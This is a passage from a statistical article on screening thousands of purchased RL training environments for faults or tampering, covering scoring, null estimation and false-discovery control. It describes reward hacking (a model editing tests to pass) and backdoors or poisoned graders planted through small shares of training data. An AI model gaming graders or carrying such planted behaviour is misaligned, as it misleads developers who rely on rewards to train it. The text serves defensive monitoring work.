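# Multiple testing and supplier-level pooling when monitoring thousands of training environments

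## Training environments, their suppliers and the false-alarm problem

Developers of large language models do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Each task sits in an environment, such as a simulated spreadsheet or a copy of a code repository with a failing test. A large developer may train on thousands of environments and buy many of them from outside companies. Some will have faults, and a few might contain deliberate changes. Reading them all would take too long, so a developer can compute a statistic for each environment and inspect those with unusual values.

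That plan has two statistical problems. When thousands of checks run at once, many results will look abnormal by chance alone, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. Also, some faults are too small to detect in any single environment but may show up in the pooled evidence from all the environments one supplier delivered.

### How a model learns from an environment

An environment is a setting in which a model attempts one or more tasks during training, together with the program that grades the attempts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. In their account, the setting determines which actions the model can take (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and what those actions do. Each task has a prompt that states an objective, and a grader, also called a verifier,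 that turns the attempt into a reward. The grader can be a set of software tests or another language model that marks the work against a rubric. In one of their examples, a clone of Excel, the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. The industry uses the term "environment" loosely, and one like the Excel clone may hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one.

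A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at one task. The model usually makes a group of rollouts at the same task, and training compares them with each other. In a widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the training program takes each rollout's reward $r_i$, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

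Suppose the model makes eight rollouts, of which two pass (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then makes the steps in the passing rollouts more likely and the steps in the failing rollouts less likely. The calculation uses only the rewards, regardless of how the model earned them. If one rollout passed because the model edited the tests, training reinforces that behavior as much as it would honest work. This is usually called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to it as the most important quality of a good environment. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, there are no differences to learn from. Buyers therefore want tasks that the model sometimes solves, and several interviewees mentioned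 a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

A reward curve, one of the records a monitor can read, plots the model's average reward in an environment against the number of training steps. It typically starts low, climbs while the model learns and then levels off. If it reaches its maximum within a few steps, the model may have found a shortcut, or the task may just have been easy to learn.

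Every point on such a curve is an average over a limited number of rollouts, so it is noisy, and more so when the developer spreads its rollouts more thinly. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts tasks ($D_T$), environments ($D_E$) and rollouts per task-environment pair ($D_\tau$) separately. When every task runs equally often in every environment, a total of $n$ rollouts gives each pair $D_\tau = n / (D_T D_E)$. A developer that adds environments on a fixed rollout budget therefore gets a noisier record of each environment.

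### Who supplies environments, and at what price

The Reflection team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes gathering several million tasks for Beam, an open-weight model, from open-source projects, outside suppliers and the team's own automated pipelines, then filtering them down to nearly one million. The open-source environments were useful early on but needed heavy filtering once the model was strong. Purchased tasks were good and difficult but expensive. Only the in-house pipelines met the requirements for quality, difficulty and scale all at once. Training produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, which would be roughly a hundred per task if spread evenly. The team kept filtering during training, removing tasks when a run exposed a new reward hack.

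Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, though especially complex software tasks can, in rare cases, reach $20,000. Replicas of simple websites cost around $20,000 each, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at near $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. The environment company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a bad task can easily waste more money than it cost to buy.

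Most sellers are small. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen such companies, and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website replicas. In an interview for *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), Halluminate's chief executive said that by October the nine-person company had four of the top five closed-source US labs as paying customers and annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures.

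Some suppliers are large. Mercor, which began as a recruiting business, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language article that relays reporting by The Information. In November Mercor announced a further $750 million of investment at a valuation of $20 billion, according to the company's own account, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). In July it had bought the environment maker Deeptune, which had by then recreated hundreds of business applications (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Such a purchase also makes it less clear what counts as one supplier, since two separately built sets of environments now share one name.

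For monitoring, the size of the typical seller probably matters more than the money. A team of nine or fifteen people is likely to reuse templates, grading code and reviewers across everything it sells. A fault in one of its environments is therefore a reason to check the others, and a fault in its shared code may slightly affect them all.

### What a buyer has to fear

A tampered environment is one that somebody deliberately altered to teach the model something the environment's buyer does not want. Because the grader determines which behaviour training strengthens, controlling even a small part of the training material can be enough. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden trigger in several models with poisoned examples that made up about 2 percent of the training data, and the models' ordinary performance held up. An honest supplier could in principle pass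 on an intruder's changes. Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack in March 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company. The article by 茄子 also recounts these events but reports no altered environments. The damage could also reach more than one customer. Halluminate sells to four rival labs, and *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes US firms whose training data also goes to Chinese firms.

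A defective environment rewards the wrong behaviour by accident. Such defects are not rare. An audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found exploitable graders across many tasks in five benchmarks for agents that use the command line. A clean environment is neither tampered with nor defective.

Reading every environment in full is impractical. The supplier Bespoke Labs, for example, builds simulated companies with large codebases, logs, support tickets, email and chat threads (Dina 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). A careful reviewer could spend a long time in one of them and still miss a small change to the grader.

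### Scores and p-values

To decide whether a result is odd, a developer needs to know what is normal. Suppose, as an invented example, that clean environments of a certain type give the reward on half of all rollouts. The developer runs 100 independent rollouts in a new environment of that type, and 60 earn the reward. Is 60 high enough to be suspicious?

The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing is wrong, here that the new environment is clean. Under it the expected count is 50. Chance makes the count vary around 50 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$. The observed count lies 10 above what one would expect, which is two standard deviations:

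$$z = \frac{60 - 50}{5} = 2$$

This number is a z-score. An environment score is a z-score that measures how many standard deviations an environment's statistic lies above the value expected for a clean environment of its type. The statistic could be the pass rate or, for instance, how often a second model judges that a passing rollout cheated.

The null distribution is the distribution of scores that clean environments produce. An environment's p-value is the probability that a clean environment would score at least as high as it did. If the null distribution is the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a score of 2 has a p-value of about 2.3 percent, a score of 3 about 0.135 percent, and a score of 4 about 0.003 percent.

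A p-value of 2.3 percent is calculated by assuming that the environment is clean, so it is not the probability that the environment is clean, though people often misread it that way. That probability also depends on how many environments in the collection are clean, and in a large collection it can differ greatly from the p-value.

### Four thousand environments

The running example and its numbers are invented. A developer trains on 4,000 environments, 200 from each of 20 suppliers, and gives each environment a score.

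- Supplier A's 200 environments all have scores shifted up by 0.3 standard deviations. Individual scores still vary as much as those of clean environments, but around 0.3 instead of 0.
- Supplier B has four strongly abnormal environments, with scores of 6.1, 5.3, 4.8 and 3.9. Its other 196 are clean.
- The remaining 18 suppliers are clean throughout.

That makes 3,796 clean environments (18 × 200, plus B's 196), whose scores follow the standard normal distribution. The example leaves the cause of A's shift open because the scores would look the same whether it came from a careless grading template or thinly spread tampering.

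The simplest policy is to flag every environment that scores above a fixed threshold. A flag is a decision to inspect an environment, not a finding that something is wrong with it. The expected number of false flags in one check is the number of clean environments times the p-value at the threshold. With 3,796 clean environments, that is about 86 false flags at a threshold of 2 (p = 0.02275) and about 5 at a threshold of 3 (p = 0.00135).

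| Threshold | False flags expected among 3,796 clean environments | Flags expected among A's 200 | B's abnormal environments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 | 8.9 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 2 of 4 |

At a threshold of 2, the developer inspects about 99 environments, of which about 86 are clean. A randomly chosen flag therefore has an 87 percent chance of being false, even though each flagged environment has a p-value below 2.3 percent. At 3, about half of the ten or so flags are false (statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate). At 4, there are almost no false flags, but the developer misses B's fourth environment, which scores 3.9. The right threshold also depends on the size of the collection. A developer that individually scored a million clean tasks, roughly the number in Beam's final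 pool, should expect 1,350 false flags above a score of 3.

A threshold between 3 and 4 works tolerably well for supplier B, but no high threshold works for supplier A. An environment at A's average score, 0.3, has a p-value of 38 percent, so more than a third of clean environments score higher. At a threshold of 2, A should get about nine flags and a clean supplier four or five. Nine flags would still be weak evidence against A, because B should get between eight and nine, and there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one of the 18 clean suppliers reaches nine by luck. At a threshold of 3, A gets no flags half the time, and at 4 its chance of getting even one is about 2 percent. The ratio of A's expected count to a clean supplier's rises from two at a threshold of 2 to more than three at 4, but by then both counts are too close to zero for anyone to see the difference.

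If the developer lowers the threshold to a score of 1, A should have about 48 environments above it, compared with 32 for a clean supplier. That gap is wide enough to notice, but only if the developer counts each supplier's environments separately. Inspecting every environment that scores above 1 would mean opening about 600 clean ones. The developer therefore has to use the same 4,000 scores to decide separately which environments to inspect and which suppliers to inspect.

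## Turning each environment's record into a comparable score

In the invented example, the 4,000 scores were given, and those from clean environments followed the standard normal distribution exactly. A real developer starts with pass counts, reward curves and verdicts from additional graders, from environments that differ in type, difficulty and number of rollouts. Converting these records into scores takes little arithmetic, but it is hard to find out how much clean environments differ from one another. Depending on that spread, a score of 4 can be alarming or ordinary.

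### What to measure

Five statistics suit this purpose, and training already produces much of the data they need. It helps to define each so that a high value is suspicious.

| Statistic | What a high value could reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | A leaked answer, or a grader that accepts bad work | Easy tasks |
| Speed of improvement over the first updates | A shortcut that is quick to learn | A skill the model had almost acquired elsewhere |
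| Gap between training reward and a held-out check that the supplier did not write | Reward earned without doing the task | The two checks measure slightly different things |
| Share of rollouts that the supplier's grader passes and a second grader fails | A faulty or altered grader | A vague task on which reasonable graders differ |
| Share of rollouts that a judge model marks as reward hacking | Exploits the model has found | Unusual but honest solutions |

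The pass rate is the crudest of these, but it can expose a leak immediately. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an environment in which a model must diagnose broken training jobs. An early version leaked answers through data attached to the prompt, and a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000. After the leak was fixed, the same rule scored 0.296. An unusually low pass rate can also point to a fault, such as a grader that rejects correct answers, so a developer who wants to catch both kinds of fault needs a second score with the sign reversed.

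Averages hide some patterns, such as many rollouts with exactly the same score. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of 147 environments, which the team ran every one to three days on 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts. The auditors looked for identical scores, among other things, and these usually meant that some constant answer earned a minimum reward.

Judge models make mistakes, sometimes many. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a test in which one detected malicious code patches with 55.4 percent accuracy. Such mistakes distort comparisons between environments mainly when the judge's error rate varies from one environment to the next. If a judge wrongly marks 5 percent of honest rollouts in every environment of a type, that 5 percent becomes part of the expected value, and an environment with 15 percent of its rollouts marked still stands out.

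None of the five statistics will detect a fault that the model has not yet found, because a grader with an unexploited hole produces a normal record.

The developer should also choose the statistic before looking at the results. Five statistics on 4,000 environments make 20,000 scores. If the five statistics were independent and the developer kept each environment's worst score, about 25 of the 3,796 clean environments would exceed 3, instead of the 5 expected with a single statistic. The running example uses one score per environment.

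### From a pass count to a score

Health regulators faced this problem earlier, with hospitals in place of environments and patients in place of rollouts. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how England's regulator used more than 1,700 data items of very different kinds to choose which hospital trusts to inspect. The regulator put the items on a common scale by converting each to a z-score, $z = (y - t)/s_0$, where $y$ is the observed statistic, $t$ its expected value and $s_0$ its standard error when nothing is wrong.

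In another invented case, the model passed 240 of its latest 400 rollouts in an environment, or 60 percent. To find $t$, the developer compares this environment with others of the same type and difficulty. Difficulty has to be measured in a way that the supplier's grader cannot affect, such as by how often an older model passed the developer's own tests. If the developer sorted by current pass rate instead, an environment with leaked answers would be grouped with easy tasks and look normal. *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar warning about adjusting for illnesses that patients develop after admission, because the treatment may have caused them.

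Next comes the movement that all environments share. Each update changes the model, and pass rates rise or fall together. Suppose the median pass rate in the comparison group was 40 percent before the latest update and is 50 percent now. Against the old figure the environment would score about 8, and against the new one it scores about 4. Half of the apparent anomaly was just a better model. (A comparison with the environment's own past is also possible. It would catch the moment when the model discovers a shortcut, but would miss a fault that had raised the pass rate from the first rollout.)

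The standard error of a raw proportion depends on the proportion, being largest near 50 percent and small near 0 or 100. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore generally use an arcsine transformation, after which the standard error is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ whatever the pass rate. With $r$ passes in $n$ rollouts and an expected pass rate of $p$, the score is

$$z = 2\sqrt{n}\left(\arcsin\sqrt{r/n} - \arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

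The two arcsines are 0.886 and 0.785, which differ by 0.1007. The standard error is $1/(2\sqrt{400}) = 0.025$, so the score is $0.1007/0.025 = 4.03$.

Without the transformation the score would have been 4.00, so the transformation hardly matters in the middle of the range, but it matters a lot for hard tasks. If the expected pass rate is 2 percent and the model passes 16 of 400 rollouts instead of 8, the untransformed score is 2.86 and the arcsine score is 2.38. An exact binomial calculation gives about 2.43. With very few rollouts, even the arcsine score is unreliable. England's health and care regulator switches to other distributions when counts are too low for methods based on the normal distribution (CQC, 2020). For pass counts, a developer can compute the exact p-value and convert it to a z-score.

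The same formula works for the share of rollouts on which graders disagree or a judge flags hacking. For an average, such as the average gap between two rewards, the developer skips the arcsine, subtracts the group's value from the environment's, and divides by the standard error.

### When a score of 4 is ordinary

Under the textbook null distribution, a clean environment scores 4.03 or more about once in 36,000 times. That figure assumes that all clean environments in the group have the same true pass rate and that rollouts are independent. Neither assumption is plausible. Two clean coding tasks of nominally equal difficulty may have stable pass rates of 45 and 55 percent, and all the rollouts on one task share its peculiarities. The result is overdispersion, meaning that clean environments vary more than sampling error alone would produce.

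More data makes the problem worse. Xia and colleagues show that the variance of the raw scores grows in proportion to the number of patients, or here rollouts. If the true values of clean environments vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$ on the arcsine scale, that variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = 1 + 4n\tau^2$$

Suppose $\tau = 0.05$, which near a 50 percent pass rate means that clean environments typically differ from the group's centre by about five percentage points. With 400 rollouts, the variance is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the score of 4.03 becomes 4.03/2.24 = 1.80. About 3.6 percent of clean environments score at least that high, so a group of 200 clean environments would contain about seven such scores.

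The developer has to estimate this spread from the scores. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give two corrections. The multiplicative one assumes that the standard error is too small by a constant factor. It averages the squared scores of the $I$ environments in the group and divides each score by the square root of the result:

$$\hat\varphi = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i z_i^2, \qquad z_{\text{adj}} = \frac{z}{\sqrt{\hat\varphi}}$$

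Squaring gives great weight to extreme scores, which may come from the environments the developer is looking for. Winsorising limits that weight. The developer ranks the scores, picks a fraction such as 10 percent, and replaces the top and bottom 10 percent with the scores at those cut-offs. The number of scores stays the same, but a score of 6.1 counts as about 1.4 in the estimate. In the running example, suppose the developer estimated the spread from supplier B's 200 environments alone. The four abnormal environments would raise $\hat\varphi$ from 1 to about 1.5, and the lowest score among them would drop from 3.9 to 3.2. With winsorising, $\hat\varphi$ would be about 1.07 and that score would stay near 3.8.

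That 1.07 includes a correction for pulling in the tails, which shrinks the spread of even perfectly clean scores. For a bell curve, the average square falls to 0.68 of its true value, so the estimate has to be divided by 0.68. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally left such a factor out because including it seemed to make the limits too wide. A regulator with a fixed inspection budget can accept the omission, but it would be a bad choice for a developer that needs accurate p-values. Every adjusted score would be about 21 percent too large, and a threshold of 3 would flag about 25 of the 3,796 clean environments instead of 5.

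The additive correction assumes instead that clean environments really do differ, with variance $\tau^2$ around a common centre $t_0$:

$$z_{\text{adj}} = \frac{y - t_0}{\sqrt{s_0^2 + \hat\tau^2}}, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \frac{I\hat\varphi - (I-1)}{\sum_i w_i - \sum_i w_i^2 / \sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the standard error of environment $i$, and a negative $\hat\tau^2$ counts as zero. If all the environments have the same number of rollouts, $\hat\tau^2$ is roughly $(\hat\varphi - 1)s_0^2$ and the two corrections agree. Otherwise they can differ widely. The table shows invented environments that all have a pass rate of 60 percent and an expected rate of 50 percent.

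| Rollouts | Raw score | Multiplicative, $\hat\varphi = 5$ | Additive, $\hat\tau = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,600 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 6,400 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

Spiegelhalter and colleagues usually prefer the additive version because, in practice, the differences between hospitals stop narrowing once the hospitals are large. For environments, the choice probably depends on whether extra rollouts cover new tasks or repeat the same one. If each new task gets eight rollouts, the multiplicative version fits because dependence within tasks inflates the standard error by a constant factor. The additive version fits when the extra rollouts all repeat one task, since that task's peculiarities never average out.

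With the additive version, the score in this example can never exceed about 2.0, however many rollouts the developer runs, because a gap of ten percentage points isn't rare when clean environments commonly differ by five. Better matching would help more than extra rollouts. If a finer comparison group halved $\tau$ to 0.025 and the gap stayed the same, the score at 400 rollouts would rise from 1.8 to 2.8.

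Some of the usual variation between environments may reflect real problems, but both corrections treat all of it as harmless. Xia and colleagues let the analyst include only a proportion $\lambda$ of the variance between units in the null variance. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the null variance in the worked case is 3 instead of 5 and the score is 2.3. The right $\lambda$ can't be determined from the data, so someone has to choose it.

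### Fitting the null distribution to the scores

The corrections above take the centre of the null distribution as given. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, estimates both the centre and the spread. He assumes that most scores near zero come from normal cases and fits a bell curve, called the empirical null, to the central part of the histogram. The curve's mean $\delta_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ replace 0 and 1, so each score $z$ becomes $(z - \delta_0)/\sigma_0$. A few extreme environments hardly affect the fit because it uses only the middle of the histogram.

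The choice of null can greatly change the number of discoveries. In a comparison of 3,226 genes between two groups of breast cancer patients, the textbook null gave 107 discoveries and the empirical null gave none. In an HIV study of 7,680 genes, the central peak had a standard deviation of 0.75, narrower than the textbook value of 1, and switching to the empirical null raised discoveries from 22 to 180. Efron also scored 3,748 California high schools on the gap in mathematics pass rates between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils, and there the empirical null had a standard deviation of 1.52.

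Efron lists four ways the textbook null can fail, and all have counterparts in training records. The data may not follow the assumed distribution. Unmeasured differences between cases may widen the spread of scores, as when two "medium" coding tasks need different libraries. The observations behind one score may depend on each other, as rollouts on the same task do. The scores themselves may also be correlated, as they probably are for environments from the same supplier.

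A single normal null distribution will not fit the whole collection if environments differ in size. Xia and colleagues studied deaths at 6,363 US dialysis facilities and found null standard deviations of 1.23 for small facilities, 1.40 for medium and 1.61 for large ones. At a nominal rate of 5 percent, testing against the textbook null flagged 12.1 percent of all facilities and 14.0 percent of the large ones. The researchers then sorted the facilities into many size groups, fitted a null in each, and drew a smooth curve through the fitted means and a straight line through the variances. This gave each facility its own null, and the flagged shares fell to between 5.1 and 6.6 percent in all three size classes. *Composite Scores for Transplant Center Evaluation* (2022) also reports that null variance rises roughly linearly with centre size. A developer could fit nulls for environments in the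 same way, using rollout counts as the measure of size.

The method needs a large majority of environments to be clean, and Efron assumes that at least 90 percent of cases are null. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites an audit that found 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks exploitable, or 16 percent. The fit may still hold, because an exploitable task scores normally if the model never exploits it. As models get better at finding exploits, fewer of these tasks will score normally, which leaves less margin for the fit.

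A fault that affects all of one supplier's environments equally is a worse problem. In the running example, supplier A's environments score 0.3 too high. If the developer fits the null to all 4,000 environments, this moves the centre by only 0.015. But if A had made every environment of some type, and the developer fitted the null to that type, the centre would move by 0.3 and A's anomaly would disappear. Half of the anomaly would disappear if A had made half of the environments of that type. The developer can avoid this by fitting each supplier's null to other suppliers' environments of the same type, where any exist.

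Estimating the null also reduces precision. In Efron's simulations, it doubled or tripled the standard error of the estimated chance that a case was null, near the usual cut-off. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that even a seemingly negligible error in the null can greatly change later results. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) objects both to assuming a bell shape and to using the resulting p-values in standard procedures. In *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023), two different bell curves fitted to one protein dataset gave 102 and 240 discoveries. The bell curve fitted poorly even to the negative controls, which were known to be null. The paper's method ranks each case against those controls instead of fitting a curve.

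### Ranking against environments known to be clean

Conformal p-values apply the same idea. The developer needs a reference set of $n$ environments that people have examined thoroughly and believe to be clean, and that played no part in designing the statistic. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the standard formula, in which $S$ is the new environment's score and $S_i$ are the reference scores:

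$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n + 1}$$

If three of 199 reference environments score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 4/200, or 2 percent. This calculation doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. The p-value is valid if a clean new environment would be exchangeable with the reference ones, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely.

The smallest p-value the formula can produce is $1/(n+1)$. With 199 references, that minimum is 0.005, and about 19 of the 3,796 clean environments would reach it by chance. Supplier B's environment, which scored 6.1, would get the same p-value as a clean environment that happened to score 3. With 999 references, the minimum is 0.001, and about four clean environments would reach it.

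Even that is too coarse for 4,000 tests. The usual procedure for limiting the false discovery rate, Benjamini–Hochberg, will flag a single stand-out at a 10 percent limit only if its p-value is at most 0.10/4,000, or 0.000025. A p-value that small requires at least 39,999 reference environments, about ten times the whole collection. If B's four abnormal environments all had the smallest possible p-value, 9,999 would be enough. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can produce smaller p-values by replacing the ranks with a smooth curve, but the guarantee no longer holds. A sensible compromise is to use the reference set to check the centre and spread of a fitted null distribution, and to rely on that distribution for the extremes.

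The guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer reuses a single set for every environment. If that set's scores happen to run low, every p-value in the collection is too small at the same time. Corrections for this exist, but they make real faults somewhat harder to detect.

Exchangeability is also hard to get, because the environments that people check thoroughly are likely to be the short and simple ones. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch in *Insider Training*, a project of the London programme LASR Labs. They tuned filters for poisoned training data to raise false alarms on 10 percent of ordinary clean prompts, then ran them on a different clean dataset, made up of harmful requests that developers use to teach models to refuse. A filter based on word frequencies flagged 77.6 percent of that dataset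 and one based on similarity of meaning flagged 13.6 percent, so the increase in false alarms depends heavily on the statistic.

### Whether faults show up in such statistics

The largest experiment on this tested whole training runs rather than single environments. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, built RFT-FaultBench from 779 runs on an arithmetic-style task. They left 11 runs normal and injected one type of fault into each of the other 768. The 16 types included inflated rewards, reward hacking and corrupted observations. The fault was obvious in 320 runs and subtle in 448. Their detector learns from normal runs how signals such as the reward, response length and the randomness of the model's choices usually develop. It then adds up a new run's departures from that profile and flags the run if the total exceeds a threshold.

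It caught 79 percent of the obvious faults and 59 percent of the subtle ones. Without the profile of normal runs, those figures fell to 12 percent and 1 percent. This strongly supports judging training signals relative to a clean reference rather than by their raw values.

The experiment included only 11 normal runs, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. Zhang and colleagues report that over 99 percent of flags were correct, but nearly all the runs were faulty, so flagging every run would have been correct about 97 percent of the time. Their figures imply one false alarm among the normal runs, or 9 percent, but the true rate could be below 1 percent or as high as 40 percent. At 9 percent, 3,796 clean environments would produce about 345 false flags. The detection rates may also be overstated, because the researchers kept only runs in which the injected fault produced its expected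 signature.

Draganov and colleagues tested deliberate tampering in reinforcement learning experiments where a poisoned grader rewarded favourable mentions of either turkeys or the United Kingdom. A quarter or a half of the 500 training prompts invited such mentions. The filter based on meaning caught 68 percent of the planted turkey prompts with 1 percent false alarms. With the same share of prompts planted for the United Kingdom, it caught 6 percent, and none of the filters caught more than 11 percent. This is probably because only 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts mention turkeys, while 2.2 percent mention the United Kingdom, so the planted United Kingdom prompts blended in. The filters read only the prompts, and nobody checked the rewards, where the poisoning took effect. It is therefore unknown whether a statistic such as disagreement between graders would have exposed the poisoning.

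## Controlling the share of flags that are false

Once every environment has a p-value, the developer must decide how small a p-value justifies an inspection. In the running example, fixed thresholds gave anything from 86 false flags to almost none, and the best choice depended on how many environments were abnormal, which a developer doesn't know in advance. The developer can instead choose a tolerable error rate and derive the threshold from it. Statisticians mostly use one of two error rates, which give different lists of flagged environments in the running example.

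### Any false flag, or too many

The family-wise error rate is the chance of raising even one false flag in the whole collection. The simplest way to limit it to a level $\alpha$ is the Bonferroni method, which flags an environment only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$, where $m$ is the number of environments. Each clean environment then has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of a false flag, so the chance of any false flag is at most $\alpha$, however the scores depend on each other. For 4,000 environments and a level of 5 percent, the p-value cut-off is 0.0000125, which corresponds to a score of 4.21. Bonferroni therefore flags supplier B's environments with scores of 6.1, 5.3 and 4.8, but misses the one at 3.9.

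Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this standard is often stricter than the problem requires. It makes sense when one error would spoil the whole conclusion, as when doctors pick a single new treatment from those that seemed to beat the old one. It makes less sense in screening, for instance of chemicals that might become drugs, where a few false leads do little harm but too many burden the next stage of work. For screening they proposed the false discovery rate. If $R$ is the number of flags and $V$ the number that fall on clean environments, then

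$$\mathrm{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

A team with a fixed inspection budget is usually screening, so a false flag wastes one inspection. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the false discovery rate this way, as wasted investigation effort divided by total effort. The family-wise rate is the better target if a flag has consequences before anyone inspects it, for example if it automatically halts a training run or suspends payments to a supplier.

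When every environment is clean, the false discovery rate equals the chance of at least one false flag, because the share of flags that are false is 100 percent if there are any flags and 0 percent if there are none. A developer who limits the false discovery rate to 10 percent will therefore still get at least one flag in up to one in ten checks of a clean collection.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

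Benjamini and Hochberg also gave a procedure that keeps the false discovery rate below a chosen limit $q$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $kq/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$.
4. Flag the environments with the $k$ smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its cut-off, flag nothing.

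With 4,000 environments and a limit of 10 percent, the cut-off for the $k$-th smallest p-value is $0.000025k$. Suppose the highest score outside B's four abnormal environments is 3.5, which is typical for a collection of this size.

| Rank $k$ | Score | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off, 10% | Bonferroni cut-off, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.0000000005 | 0.000025 | 0.0000125 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.00000006 | 0.000050 | 0.0000125 |
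| 3 | 4.8 | 0.0000008 | 0.000075 | 0.0000125 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.000048 | 0.000100 | 0.0000125 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.00023 | 0.000125 | 0.0000125 |

The fourth p-value meets its cut-off and all later ones miss theirs, so the procedure flags all four of B's abnormal environments. The different percentages don't explain the extra flag, because Bonferroni at 10 percent would still miss the score of 3.9, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 5 percent would still narrowly catch it (a p-value of 0.000048 against a cut-off of 0.000050).

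The environments at the top of the list make it easier to flag the next one. If all four of B's abnormal environments had scored 3.9, the first would have failed its own comparison, because its p-value of 0.000048 is above the threshold of 0.000025. The fourth would have passed, so the procedure would have flagged all four, while Bonferroni would have flagged none.

Neither method flags anything from supplier A here, which is the usual result. If the scores were randomly drawn again, A would get at least one flag about 8 percent of the time under Benjamini–Hochberg and about 1 percent of the time under Bonferroni.

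Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. Lower mortality with one treatment, reported at a p-value of 0.0095, was one of 15 comparisons. At the 5 percent level, only the three smallest p-values are significant under Bonferroni, and they concern allergic reactions and bleeding. The mortality p-value is the fourth smallest. The new procedure compares it with 0.013, so the mortality result is significant too.

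### Why the procedure works

The reasoning, informally, is that at any cut-off $t$, the developer should expect at most $mt$ clean environments to have p-values below $t$. If $R(t)$ environments are below the cut-off, the share of them that are clean is roughly $mt/R(t)$ or less. The procedure picks the highest cut-off at which this estimate is at most $q$.

That isn't a proof, because the procedure chooses the cut-off after seeing the data. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, give a short one for independent p-values. Take one clean environment and hold all the other p-values fixed. They determine a number $k$ such that the procedure flags this environment exactly when its own p-value is at most $kq/m$, and then raises $k$ flags in total. The chance that a clean environment has so small a p-value is $kq/m$. If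 it does, this one false flag adds $1/k$ to the false share. Its expected contribution is

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{kq}{m} = \frac{q}{m}$$

The $k$ cancels, so each clean environment's contribution is the same whatever the other environments look like. Summing over the $m_0$ clean environments gives a false discovery rate of exactly $m_0q/m$. In the running example that is $3{,}796/4{,}000 \times 10$ percent, or about 9.5 percent.

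This is an average over many possible draws. About three times in five, no clean environment is flagged. About a quarter of the time, one is flagged, which usually makes the false share 20 percent. The rest of the time, two or more are flagged. The developer sees only one of these outcomes and can't tell from the list which it is.

### Estimating how many environments are clean

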